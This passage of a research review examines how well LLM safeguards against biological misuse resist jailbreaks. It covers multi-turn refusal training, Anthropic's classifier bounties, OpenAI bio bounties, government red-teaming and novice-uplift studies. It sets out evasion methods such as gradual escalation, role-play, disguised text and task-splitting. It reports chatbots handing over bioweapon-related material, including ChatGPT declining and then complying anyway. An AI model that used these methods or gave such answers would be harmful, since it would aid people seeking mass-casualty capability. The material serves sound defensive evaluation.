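| Defense | Llama 3.1 8B: automated | Llama: human | Llama: harmless refused | Qwen3-8B: automated | Qwen: human | Qwen: harmless refused |
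|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 62.0% | 30.0% | 50.8% | 77.7% | 15.6% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 30.6% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 40.1% | 64.4% | 40.9% |
| MTSA | 38.4% | 52.9% | 36.5% | 20.9% | 29.1% | 53.5% |
| MUSE-D | 38.2% | 54.7% | 33.2% | 12.4% | 38.5% | 40.9% |
| X-Boundary | 2.1% | 48.0% | 50.3% | 32.0% | 72.6% | 49.1% |
| Decision, label reward | 1.2% | 41.5% | 54.4% | 2.9% | 24.8% | 56.8% |
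| Decision, judge reward | 3.1% | 28.9% | 50.0% | 9.9% | 36.9% | 42.6% |

MTSA and MUSE-D both train the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. Every defense did worse against the human conversations than against the automated ones. On Llama, X-Boundary stopped 98% of the automated attacks but only about half of the human ones. This is similar to the 2024 result, even though the model had trained on conversations. Multi-turn training seems to protect best against the kinds of conversation it includes, just as single-turn training protected best against single messages.

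The human results probably understate the danger. Ma and colleagues replayed messages that people had written for other models, so nobody could respond to a refusal by trying something else. They list attackers who adapt as an open problem. The training data also partly resembled the human attacks, because two of its five kinds of attack follow tactics from the red-teamers' own classification. Even so, the best defense failed on 28.9% of the human conversations with Llama and 24.8% with Qwen.

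The explicit decision to refuse or comply does seem to have a large effect on whether the answer is safe. When the researchers wrote a refusal decision into the model's answer, even models without the new training gave safe replies every time. When they wrote in a decision to comply, the untrained models became much less safe, while the trained ones stayed considerably safer. Because this is an intervention, it gives better evidence of cause than a probe can. A version trained without the decision line was also weaker against the human conversations than the original, undefended Llama.

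The method also gives some direct evidence that refusing after a misleading conversation differs from stopping once a harmful answer has begun. On Qwen, the instructions to assess and decide lowered the human ASR to 53.1% without any training, and training with the label reward lowered it further to 24.8%. But when the researchers forced a refusal decision and then supplied the start of a harmful reply, the trained Qwen models did only slightly better than the untrained ones. On Llama, training improved results on both tests.

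With the label reward, the share of harmless questions refused rose from 30.0% to 54.4% on Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% on Qwen. A model that refuses more than half of such questions would frustrate people with legitimate work on sensitive subjects, including many biologists, though Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest. The questions were chosen because they tend to provoke unnecessary refusals, so the rate in everyday use would be lower. Adding more harmful conversations to the training data made the model more resistant to human attacks, but also made it refuse even more harmless questions.

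Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, report a better balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason about how a conversation develops, using 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 that were harmless but touched on sensitive subjects. Across seven sets of multi-turn attacks, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 14.5%, compared with 31.4% for the best competing defense and 74.9% for the undefended model. The trained model answered 93.3% of the harmless questions in tests for excessive refusal.

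Because the tests differed, we can't say that this model is better than Ma and colleagues'. But the 600 sensitive conversations may account for part of its lower refusal rate. Ma and colleagues took their harmless examples from a general collection of chats, which would give a model less training in distinguishing dangerous requests from legitimate questions on the same subject. DERTA's developers had likewise reduced unnecessary refusals by adding a small number of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

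## Bug bounties and expert testing of systems with added filters

Refusal training, unlearning and circuit breakers all change the model itself. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can also use classifiers to filter what goes into and comes out of the model, which the 2024 experiment at Scale AI and UC Berkeley did not include. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered outsiders money to break systems with such filters, and experts at a British government institute have also attacked them. Filters seem to make hazardous biological information much harder to extract than refusals alone do, but the institute's experts have got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

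### How the filters work

A model responds to each request in the context of the conversation so far, so an attacker can use earlier messages to make a hazardous request look innocent. A classifier only labels text as harmful or harmless and doesn't take part in the conversation, so an attacker can't lead it step by step into cooperating. An output classifier that processes only the answer, without the earlier messages, can block a hazardous procedure whatever led up to it.

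An input classifier may miss a request whose purpose becomes clear only from the reply, and an output classifier may miss an answer that makes sense only alongside the request. A filter that reads the whole exchange can compare the request with the reply and, when a user escalates gradually, read the latest answer alongside all of the user's earlier requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the classifiers that Anthropic built as filters around its Claude models. The researchers started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. A version of Claude without safety training wrote example requests and answers for each category. Other programs translated and paraphrased the examples, rewrote them as known types of jailbreak, and generated new attacks, including multi-turn ones. The researchers trained the classifiers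 on the results. When a new threat appears, they can change the list and generate new examples.

Chat users see an answer while the model is still writing it, so the output classifier has to judge unfinished text. Sharma and colleagues trained it with this loss:

loss = λ × next-token loss + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as pₜ moves away from y. The next-token loss, weighted by λ, preserves the classifier's general language ability.

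During training, pₜ gradually changes from the estimate at the current token to the highest estimate so far. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, the highest so far are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. This matches how the filter works in use, since harmless text later in an answer can't reverse a decision to stop the answer. In an automated test of a later version, the system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. In 1.17% of the attempts, the output classifier intervened only after harmful information had appeared.

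### The first bounty

For the first large test, Sharma and colleagues put the classifiers around Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. This estimate may be too high because the researchers adjusted it using hours that participants reported themselves.

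Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak for ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The program offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak worked on, and paid out $95,000 in total. Participants' methods included gradual escalation, role-play, disguised text and dividing a task into harmless-looking parts.

To grade the answers, the researchers had a version of Claude without safeguards answer each question and used a language model to list the key facts in its answers. An answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's average score against this list. The method doesn't check the science independently, so a mistake the unguarded model often made could end up on the list.

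None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail the unguarded model gave, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required the same detail as the unguarded model, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. Under the half-detail standard, four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest.

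In some ways, the participants had an easier task than a real attacker. They knew how the system was built, and for most of the program they could resubmit after learning which of their answers had passed. Many of the best reports also scored well mainly because of weaknesses in the grading. In these reports, participants asked harmless-sounding versions of the questions and earned points with very long answers, which Sharma and colleagues judged much less useful than the unguarded model's answers. On the other hand, participants could claim a reward at half detail, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger.

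One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this as a classifier failure. A real attacker could have used the same error, though, so the result is better evidence about the filter than about the deployed system.

### What the protection cost

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. Hardly anyone would keep using a chatbot that refused so often, and a system that refused everything would also have passed the test. The bounty therefore showed that strong resistance was possible, but not with a refusal rate that a company could accept.

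Sharma and colleagues then enlarged the list of harmless topics, reset the blocking thresholds and used a smaller model for the classifiers. The improved method refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic when applied to the bounty's subject matter. It also did better than the prototype on saved attack prompts, but the participants had no chance to adapt their attacks to it.

A version of the filters for chemical weapons lowered the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase in refusals was larger for questions related to chemistry, so scientists would notice the filters more than the average user.

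### How much the refusals contributed

Sharma and colleagues also tested the parts of the system separately by giving a random sample of the participants' attack prompts to four versions of the system. They again counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answer.

| System | ASR |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training, including refusals | about 14% |
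| Safety training and an input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

About 84% of the prompts failed even on a model with no safety training, which refuses almost nothing, so they would have failed without any safeguards. Sharma and colleagues think this is because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards, so the model answered the changed question and didn't include enough of the facts on the list.

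Out of 1,000 such prompts, about 160 would succeed with no protection. Safety training would stop 20 of them, the input classifier another 120, and the output classifier 15 of the remaining 20. Refusals therefore seem to add little once people have reworked their requests to get past safeguards. This fits the results of the 2024 experiment.

Refusals may be more useful than the small first step suggests. Participants had every reason to drop plain requests that Claude would refuse, so the sample is weak evidence of how well refusals work against someone who simply asks. The researchers also added the protections in a fixed order and didn't test the classifiers around a model without refusals, so the results don't show how many attacks the classifiers would let through on their own. The classifiers' scores may also be too high, because most of the saved prompts had already failed against similar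 filters.

### Partial answers and long processes

Willison (2025) was disappointed that the bounty required a single universal jailbreak that answered every question, because one that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argue that a person without training needs reliable, detailed help with nearly every step of a complex process, and can't tell when an answer is wrong. They illustrate this with a simple model of a process that has N steps and fails if any step fails.

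The model gives a person a 95% chance of completing a step with a fully detailed answer and a 50% chance with half the detail. Based on the best participant, who got full detail on six questions out of ten, it assumes a 60% chance of a full answer and a 40% chance of half an answer at each step. The chance of completing one step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

The chance of completing each step is 0.77 with the filters and 0.95 with an unguarded model. If the steps are independent, the chances of completing all N are 0.77ᴺ and 0.95ᴺ, respectively.

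| Steps | Without filters | With filters | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 1.2-fold |
| 5 | 77% | 27% | 2.9-fold |
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% | 8.2-fold |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | about 36,000-fold |

Sharma and colleagues used random simulations of the model to calculate a reduction of about 100,000-fold for 50 steps. They present this figure as an illustration, not an estimate of real risk, and consider their assumptions generous to the attacker.

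The huge reduction depends on people never retrying a failed step. If they could tell when a step had failed and try it once more, with the same chance of success, the chance of completing each step would rise to 94.7% with the filters and 99.75% without them. Over 50 steps, the overall chances would be about 6.6% and 88%, so the filters would reduce the chance of success only 13-fold. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real people could recover from some errors by asking further questions.

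Their reply to critics like Willison is therefore convincing when the user is a novice who needs help with a long process and can't check the results. It is much weaker when the user is a trained biologist who lacks one or two pieces of information, because a partial jailbreak might supply them.

### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's project page, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four participants cleared all eight levels, all in the last two days. *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, which ran the bounties, reports that one winner used a universal jailbreak, another used one that was borderline universal,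 and two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

The difference between one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours and none in the earlier bounty's 4,720 hours could easily be luck. Anthropic reported that the most successful methods were disguised text, role-play, word substitution and prompt injection. It did not list gradual escalation. This hints that filters change which attacks work best, although Anthropic did not publish success rates for each method.

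Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly trigger them and fix weaknesses as they appear.

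### Reading the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further bounties at Anthropic, with eight questions each. The system under attack had separate input and output classifiers. Some attackers broke up a request so that the input classifier didn't detect it, while others disguised the answer so that the output classifier didn't detect it. To address this, the researchers used an exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then, as the model writes its answer, checks the answer together with the conversation.

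An exchange classifier needs more compute because a larger model has to read everything. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a two-stage version, in which a lightweight classifier reads all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a better one. The final version replaces the first classifier with a linear probe on the internal states that Claude already computes. They estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

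In the table, a high-risk finding is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail. A universal attack got answers to all eight.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk findings | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
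| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The separate classifiers had the same basic design as the prototype that nobody had fully broken in the first bounty. This time, people found four universal jailbreaks, which they said took an average of 27 hours each. The model and the questions had changed, but the new version also refused far fewer ordinary requests, so much of the prototype's strength may have come from refusing so often. The one universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

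Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and produced only one high-risk finding, which took 30 hours and wasn't universal. If the final version were no safer per query than the separate classifiers, it would still have done this well about one time in seven. The three newer versions together had eight findings in 993,000 queries, and luck alone would produce a gap that large from the separate classifiers about one time in 20. The evidence for the newer designs is therefore fairly good taken together, but weak for any one of them. Anthropic also changed half of the questions and the rewards between bounties.

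Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025, which suggests a sevenfold improvement. Their own version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like improvement is much smaller. The exchange classifier and the two-stage version both refused slightly less than the final system. The large improvement was in the amount of compute used, which matters because a company is more likely to run a filter on all its traffic if it needs little compute.

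The final version combines two scores for any exchange that the probe finds suspicious:

score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Positive scores indicate harmful content, and negative scores indicate harmless content. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 1.2, so a strong probe score can outweigh a classifier's mistake. On saved human attacks, the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, and the combination did better than either alone.

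However, the probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, so an attack that fools the probe completely never reaches the second stage. This is a concern because, in the study of escalating conversations at Microsoft, a long build-up made harmful answers look harmless to that study's probes. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on a much wider variety of attacks, and the bounty result suggests this helped. They also found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which could be a problem for biologists.

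A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak doesn't show that none exists. Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues) reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, which had mostly withstood thousands of hours of human effort. Human testing alone is therefore not enough to judge a filter, just as automated testing alone was not enough to judge the refusals of 2024.

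Developers can't count on jailbreaks to degrade a model's answers so much that they no longer help an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very hard science questions, and its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. They warned that attackers could probably find methods that did less damage. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) supports this warning, reporting a loss of less than 5% under the most effective attack on three newer Claude models.

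### Government experts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, offers a more independent view than company bounties. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of work on more than 30 systems released up to October 2025. The institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

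The effort the experts needed varied widely between systems. For one leading system, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse. For another, released six months later, the experts needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. The institute attributes the progress to better safety training, faster repair of weaknesses, and extra layers of protection, including filters like Anthropic's.

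This 40-fold increase compares only two systems that the institute doesn't name, so it doesn't measure how fast the industry is improving. The test also recorded whether the models complied, not whether a novice could have used the answers. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop such an attack. Seven hours is still a small obstacle for a capable group, and once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others can use it with much less effort until the company blocks it.

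Some recent systems could be broken with simple, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. Biological misuse was among the best-defended subjects, and the same model was often much easier to break on other topics. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off its filters and use cheap methods to remove its trained refusals.

More capable models aren't necessarily safer. Using attacks from a public competition, the institute compared models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attack. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. Companies can therefore improve their safeguards, but one company's good result is weak evidence about another's product.

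### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI began its own series in July 2025 with *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which invited people with experience in red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk to attack ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks. The challenge was to find a single prompt that would make it answer all ten safety questions about biology and chemistry. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set a similar task for OpenAI's next main model that September.

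OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal prompt and $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions with several prompts. Participants had to start from a new chat and avoid triggering the company's moderation. Later announcements mention no prize for using several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five and again offered $25,000 for one universal prompt, though OpenAI could pay smaller rewards for partial success.

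In July 2026, OpenAI turned the bounty into a permanent private program. Its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled the top reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6. OpenAI may have raised the reward because universal jailbreaks had become harder to find, or just because it wanted more people to look for them.

Rewarding a single prompt makes sense if the main worry is a jailbreak that spreads online, because anyone could copy it. But it is a poor way to find weaknesses in long conversations. Testers who respond to each answer, as the people in the 2024 experiment did, may get dangerous information without finding one prompt that works on every question, which they would need to claim the main prize.

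OpenAI's terms also limit what the public can learn. Participants sign a nondisclosure agreement, which in the GPT-5.5 program covered all prompts, answers and findings. Keeping working jailbreaks secret is reasonable, especially in biology. But OpenAI could publish the number of participants, the hours they spent and how many questions they got answered without revealing their methods, as Anthropic has done. The July 2026 announcement includes none of these figures. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a bounty has no announced winner because the defense was strong or because participants made little effort.

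Anthropic continued its program in May 2025 by moving participants to an invitation-only bounty on Claude Opus 4, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The company also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had found on social media or public forums. Such reports can alert it to attacks that are already circulating, which a private contest can miss.

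### Models of late 2026

Companies increasingly describe several layers of protection in the documents they publish with new models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and later checks of usage to detect and stop misuse. OpenAI also claims that the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, better account for context from other conversations. This could help against an attacker who spreads a request over several chats, because a filter that reads one exchange at a time can't connect them.

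OpenAI reports in GPT-6 Astra's system card, a document on the model's testing and safety, that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. The company bases this on its own tests and on attacks by internal and external teams. It also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model responds more safely to difficult requests from human red-teamers, including when the danger comes from context rather than an explicit request.

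Human red-teamers exploited these weaknesses in 2024, so the claims matter, but the claims come from the developer. The most specific number in *Path to Astra* is for cybersecurity, where Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This can't substitute for a biology result, because the UK AI Security Institute found that protection often varies greatly between subjects.

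Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* states that Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same chemical and biological safeguards as Claude Opus 5, and that the company treats Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, one of its levels for chemical and biological risk. Using the same safeguards is sensible if the filters work equally well around both models. But the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ uses a probe that reads the internal states of the model it protects. A developer using that design has to fit the probe to each new model, so bounty results for one model are only indirect evidence about the next.

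Alongside the filters, Anthropic uses offline monitoring, access controls, bug bounties, threat intelligence and rapid response, according to one of its risk reports. These layers could matter a great deal against human attackers. In the last bounty that Cunningham and colleagues describe, participants made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk weakness. Anthropic expected those attempts and let them continue, but an ordinary customer who kept triggering the filters would risk an investigation or a ban long before reaching that number. Someone who arrives with a finished jailbreak, or spreads the work over many accounts, would be much harder to catch this way.

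## Reports from experts and novices using deployed chatbots

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that researchers at the networking and security company Cisco had obtained potentially dangerous answers about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Three months earlier, the New York Times had described conversations in which biosecurity experts got alarming material from the same products. Both reports show that skilled people could still get past the safeguards on public chatbots. Neither measures how often this works or how much the answers would help someone who wanted to do harm. Two studies from February 2026 address the second question by testing what novices could do with access to AI models.

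### Cisco's tests

The Cisco researchers gradually steered each conversation around the model's restrictions, according to Digital Trends. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI threat research, told the Journal that no model can be fully protected from a persistent enough user. Press accounts don't give the model versions, the number of conversations or who judged the answers. The result therefore shows that the researchers could get past each product's restrictions, but not how hard this was or how often attempts succeeded.

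Cisco had published a much more detailed study on a broader subject in May 2026. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five companies with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The table shows some of the success rates.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
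| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* gives a range of 8% to 88% as if it applied to questions about biological weapons. Those figures match the multi-turn results in the May study, which covered harms in general and gave no separate rate for biology. The 88% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance of getting bioweapon information from a chatbot.

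The rates are also hard to interpret as the chance that a conversation includes a successful attack. Conley and Chang counted about 4.8 attacks per conversation. If every conversation had that many, Claude Opus 4.5's 11.16% rate could mean that 11% to 54% of conversations had at least one success, depending on how much the successes clustered. Conley and Chang took the success and failure labels from an existing Cisco dataset without judging the answers again, and they don't say how many labels came from people.

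For most of the models in the table, the multi-turn rate is much higher than the single-turn rate, which fits the 2024 experiment. The multi-turn rate was lower for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and the two other Nova models in the study. But the researchers did not match each conversation with a single message making the same request, so the choice of prompts may explain part of the difference between the columns. Of the five multi-turn strategies they compared, gradual escalation had the lowest average success rate (20.04%) and role-play had the highest (29.89%).

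Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and instructions that surround a finished product. In its summary of the study, Cisco concludes that protection has to move to filters and monitoring outside the model. Cisco sells such software, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Anthropic's bounty results support it.

### Conversations with ordinary users

The Journal also reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons since OpenAI upgraded it in summer 2025. Biology and terrorism experts reviewed some of these conversations and found some answers lethally accurate and simple enough for someone with high school biology to follow, according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*. Their judgment is better evidence of accuracy than the successes of the mostly untrained red-teamers in 2024. But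 it covers only "some" answers, and the press accounts omit how many conversations the experts read and how they were selected.

OpenAI's internal tests had shown by 2024 that extended questioning could lead ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance, according to Digital Trends. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Journal that the company's safeguards had since become "significantly stronger".

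OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not alert the authorities, and no US law required it to. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) notes that similar requests to other companies' chatbots may have come from people testing the systems, and the same could be true here. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days. Without such a requirement, outsiders learn about these conversations mainly when someone gives them to a journalist.

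### What the biosecurity experts found

Gabriel Dance obtained more than a dozen conversations from scientists for the New York Times article, which The Star reprinted in full as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). AI companies had hired some of the scientists to test their models. One of the scientists, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, was testing an unreleased model when it gave him a plan for a biological attack. He said it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". If so, the model was doing more than repeating hints from the conversation. The company added some safeguards after his test, but Relman considered them insufficient.

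Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT who has advised Anthropic and OpenAI, shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. He sometimes played a role but often asked as a scientist interested in virology. Another scientist, who remained anonymous, asked Google's Deep Research tool for a sensitive virology protocol and received 8,000 words of instructions. He thought the instructions could still have helped a malicious person significantly, despite the errors he found in them.

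In one of Esvelt's conversations, ChatGPT repeatedly warned that what he was asking for was dangerous, declined to help, and then did a version of the task anyway. It had already given a reason for refusing, so it can't simply have failed to detect the risk. The journalists tried a standard jailbreak themselves, and ChatGPT discussed details of a lethal virus.

The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the chatbots' proposals "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan. However, the scientists who supplied the transcripts chose which ones to share, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. The transcripts also show what chatbots give an expert, who knows which questions to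 ask and when to challenge an answer.

### The companies' reply

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told the Times that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google's biologists judged that the answers Esvelt had received from an earlier Gemini model were public information and not harmful. OpenAI said the example in which ChatGPT had first declined did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do real harm. Alexandra Sanderford, who works on safety at Anthropic, distinguished text that sounds plausible from what a person would need to act.

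The experts reply that a chatbot does more than reproduce public documents, because it can gather scattered material, fit it to a particular goal and help with the planning. Dozens of experts told the Times that AI was one of several recent advances that had meaningfully raised the risk by increasing the number of people who could cause harm. Google says that its newest models no longer answer the more serious requests. This gives the experts' view some support, since there would be little reason to withhold information that added nothing to a web search.

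A product may still offer an older model that answers questions the newer one refuses. When the Times asked Claude about an agricultural threat that Anthropic had told it to avoid, Claude refused and suggested switching to an earlier version, which discussed the subject in detail. Sanderford said Anthropic did this intentionally because older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

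The Times rightly withheld the most dangerous details, so readers can't check whether the answers were harmless. But researchers can test the claim about public information by comparing people who have chatbots with people who have only the internet.

### Novices on computer-based biology tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer). Their 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered written questions over two months, switching between the two conditions from task to task. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each did coding tasks in only one condition.

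In the control condition, participants could search the web with AI features turned off. In the other, they could also use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. They had at least an hour and a half for each task and up to 13 hours for the longest.

The paper's headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This number is an odds ratio, which compares not the accuracies themselves but the odds:

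odds = p / (1 − p)

Here p is the probability of a correct answer. An accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. Measured accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%.

| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
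| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| One laboratory coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

These results are strong evidence that chatbots do more than repeat what a novice could easily find online. The control group had the same internet access and plenty of time, but did much worse on most tasks. The comparison with experts is less impressive than it looks, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on the three tests in the table.

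Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight sets on which models did not improve performance. All participants received the key scientific paper for that task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made it a test of reading the right source rather than finding it. If they are right, models help novices largely by finding and selecting information. That would fit the companies' claim that the material is public, but it would also show why the claim offers little reassurance. However, part of the task's instructions was accidentally missing, which makes the result less reliable.

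On the molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of the novices who used them, so the novices did not get everything the models could offer. Participants were also overconfident. When those with models said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% in the control group. A novice who gets dangerous information from a chatbot may therefore not know which parts of it to trust.

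### Whether safeguards got in the novices' way

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty overcoming the safeguards. They conclude that current safety techniques barely reduce dangerous use in realistic situations.

The number can't support such a broad conclusion. It comes from a language model's reading of comments that participants wrote about their work. The researchers asked participants to comment on when a model had been unhelpful or frustrating but did not specifically ask about refusals, so someone could have run into a safeguard without mentioning it. The percentages in this part of the paper all fit a total of 77, although only 57 people took part, so the researchers probably counted some participants more than once.

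The participants ranged from students to expert red-teamers, and some had experience in testing models or writing prompts. The paper doesn't give separate results for people without this experience. Many of the tasks involved laboratory troubleshooting that a legitimate biologist might need help with, which a well-designed safeguard should often allow. The study shows that novices could spend hours working on dual-use biology with ordinary models and produce much better answers, but it doesn't measure how often an untrained person could get past a refusal of an openly dangerous request.

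### From a correct answer to laboratory work

A correct answer from a chatbot does not guarantee a result in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly by randomly assigning novices to do laboratory work with or without language models. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

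The two groups started with similarly little experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale covering skills such as pipetting and cell culture. Hardly anyone in either group finished the sequence, so the small difference in completion rates does not suggest that the models made things worse. The trial is good evidence that models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence against a modest benefit, because counting only those who finished leaves out whether the models helped others get further before failing. More recent models may also help more.

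In an earlier paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, the American research institute RAND found that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance for a sensitive virology procedure in conversations with researchers. RAND concluded that such models could already guide motivated users towards developing biological weapons. Accurate guidance is necessary for that, but the trial suggests that beginners often can't carry out difficult laboratory work even with a model's help. RAND's conclusion could still hold for users with more training.

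Several of the experts in the Times article make the same distinction. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to a Swiss watch that an amateur could not take apart and reassemble. He was more worried about experienced people using AI, who may need only a partial answer. They are also the hardest group to stop without hindering science, because their questions look like any other biologist's.

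### The cost to working biologists

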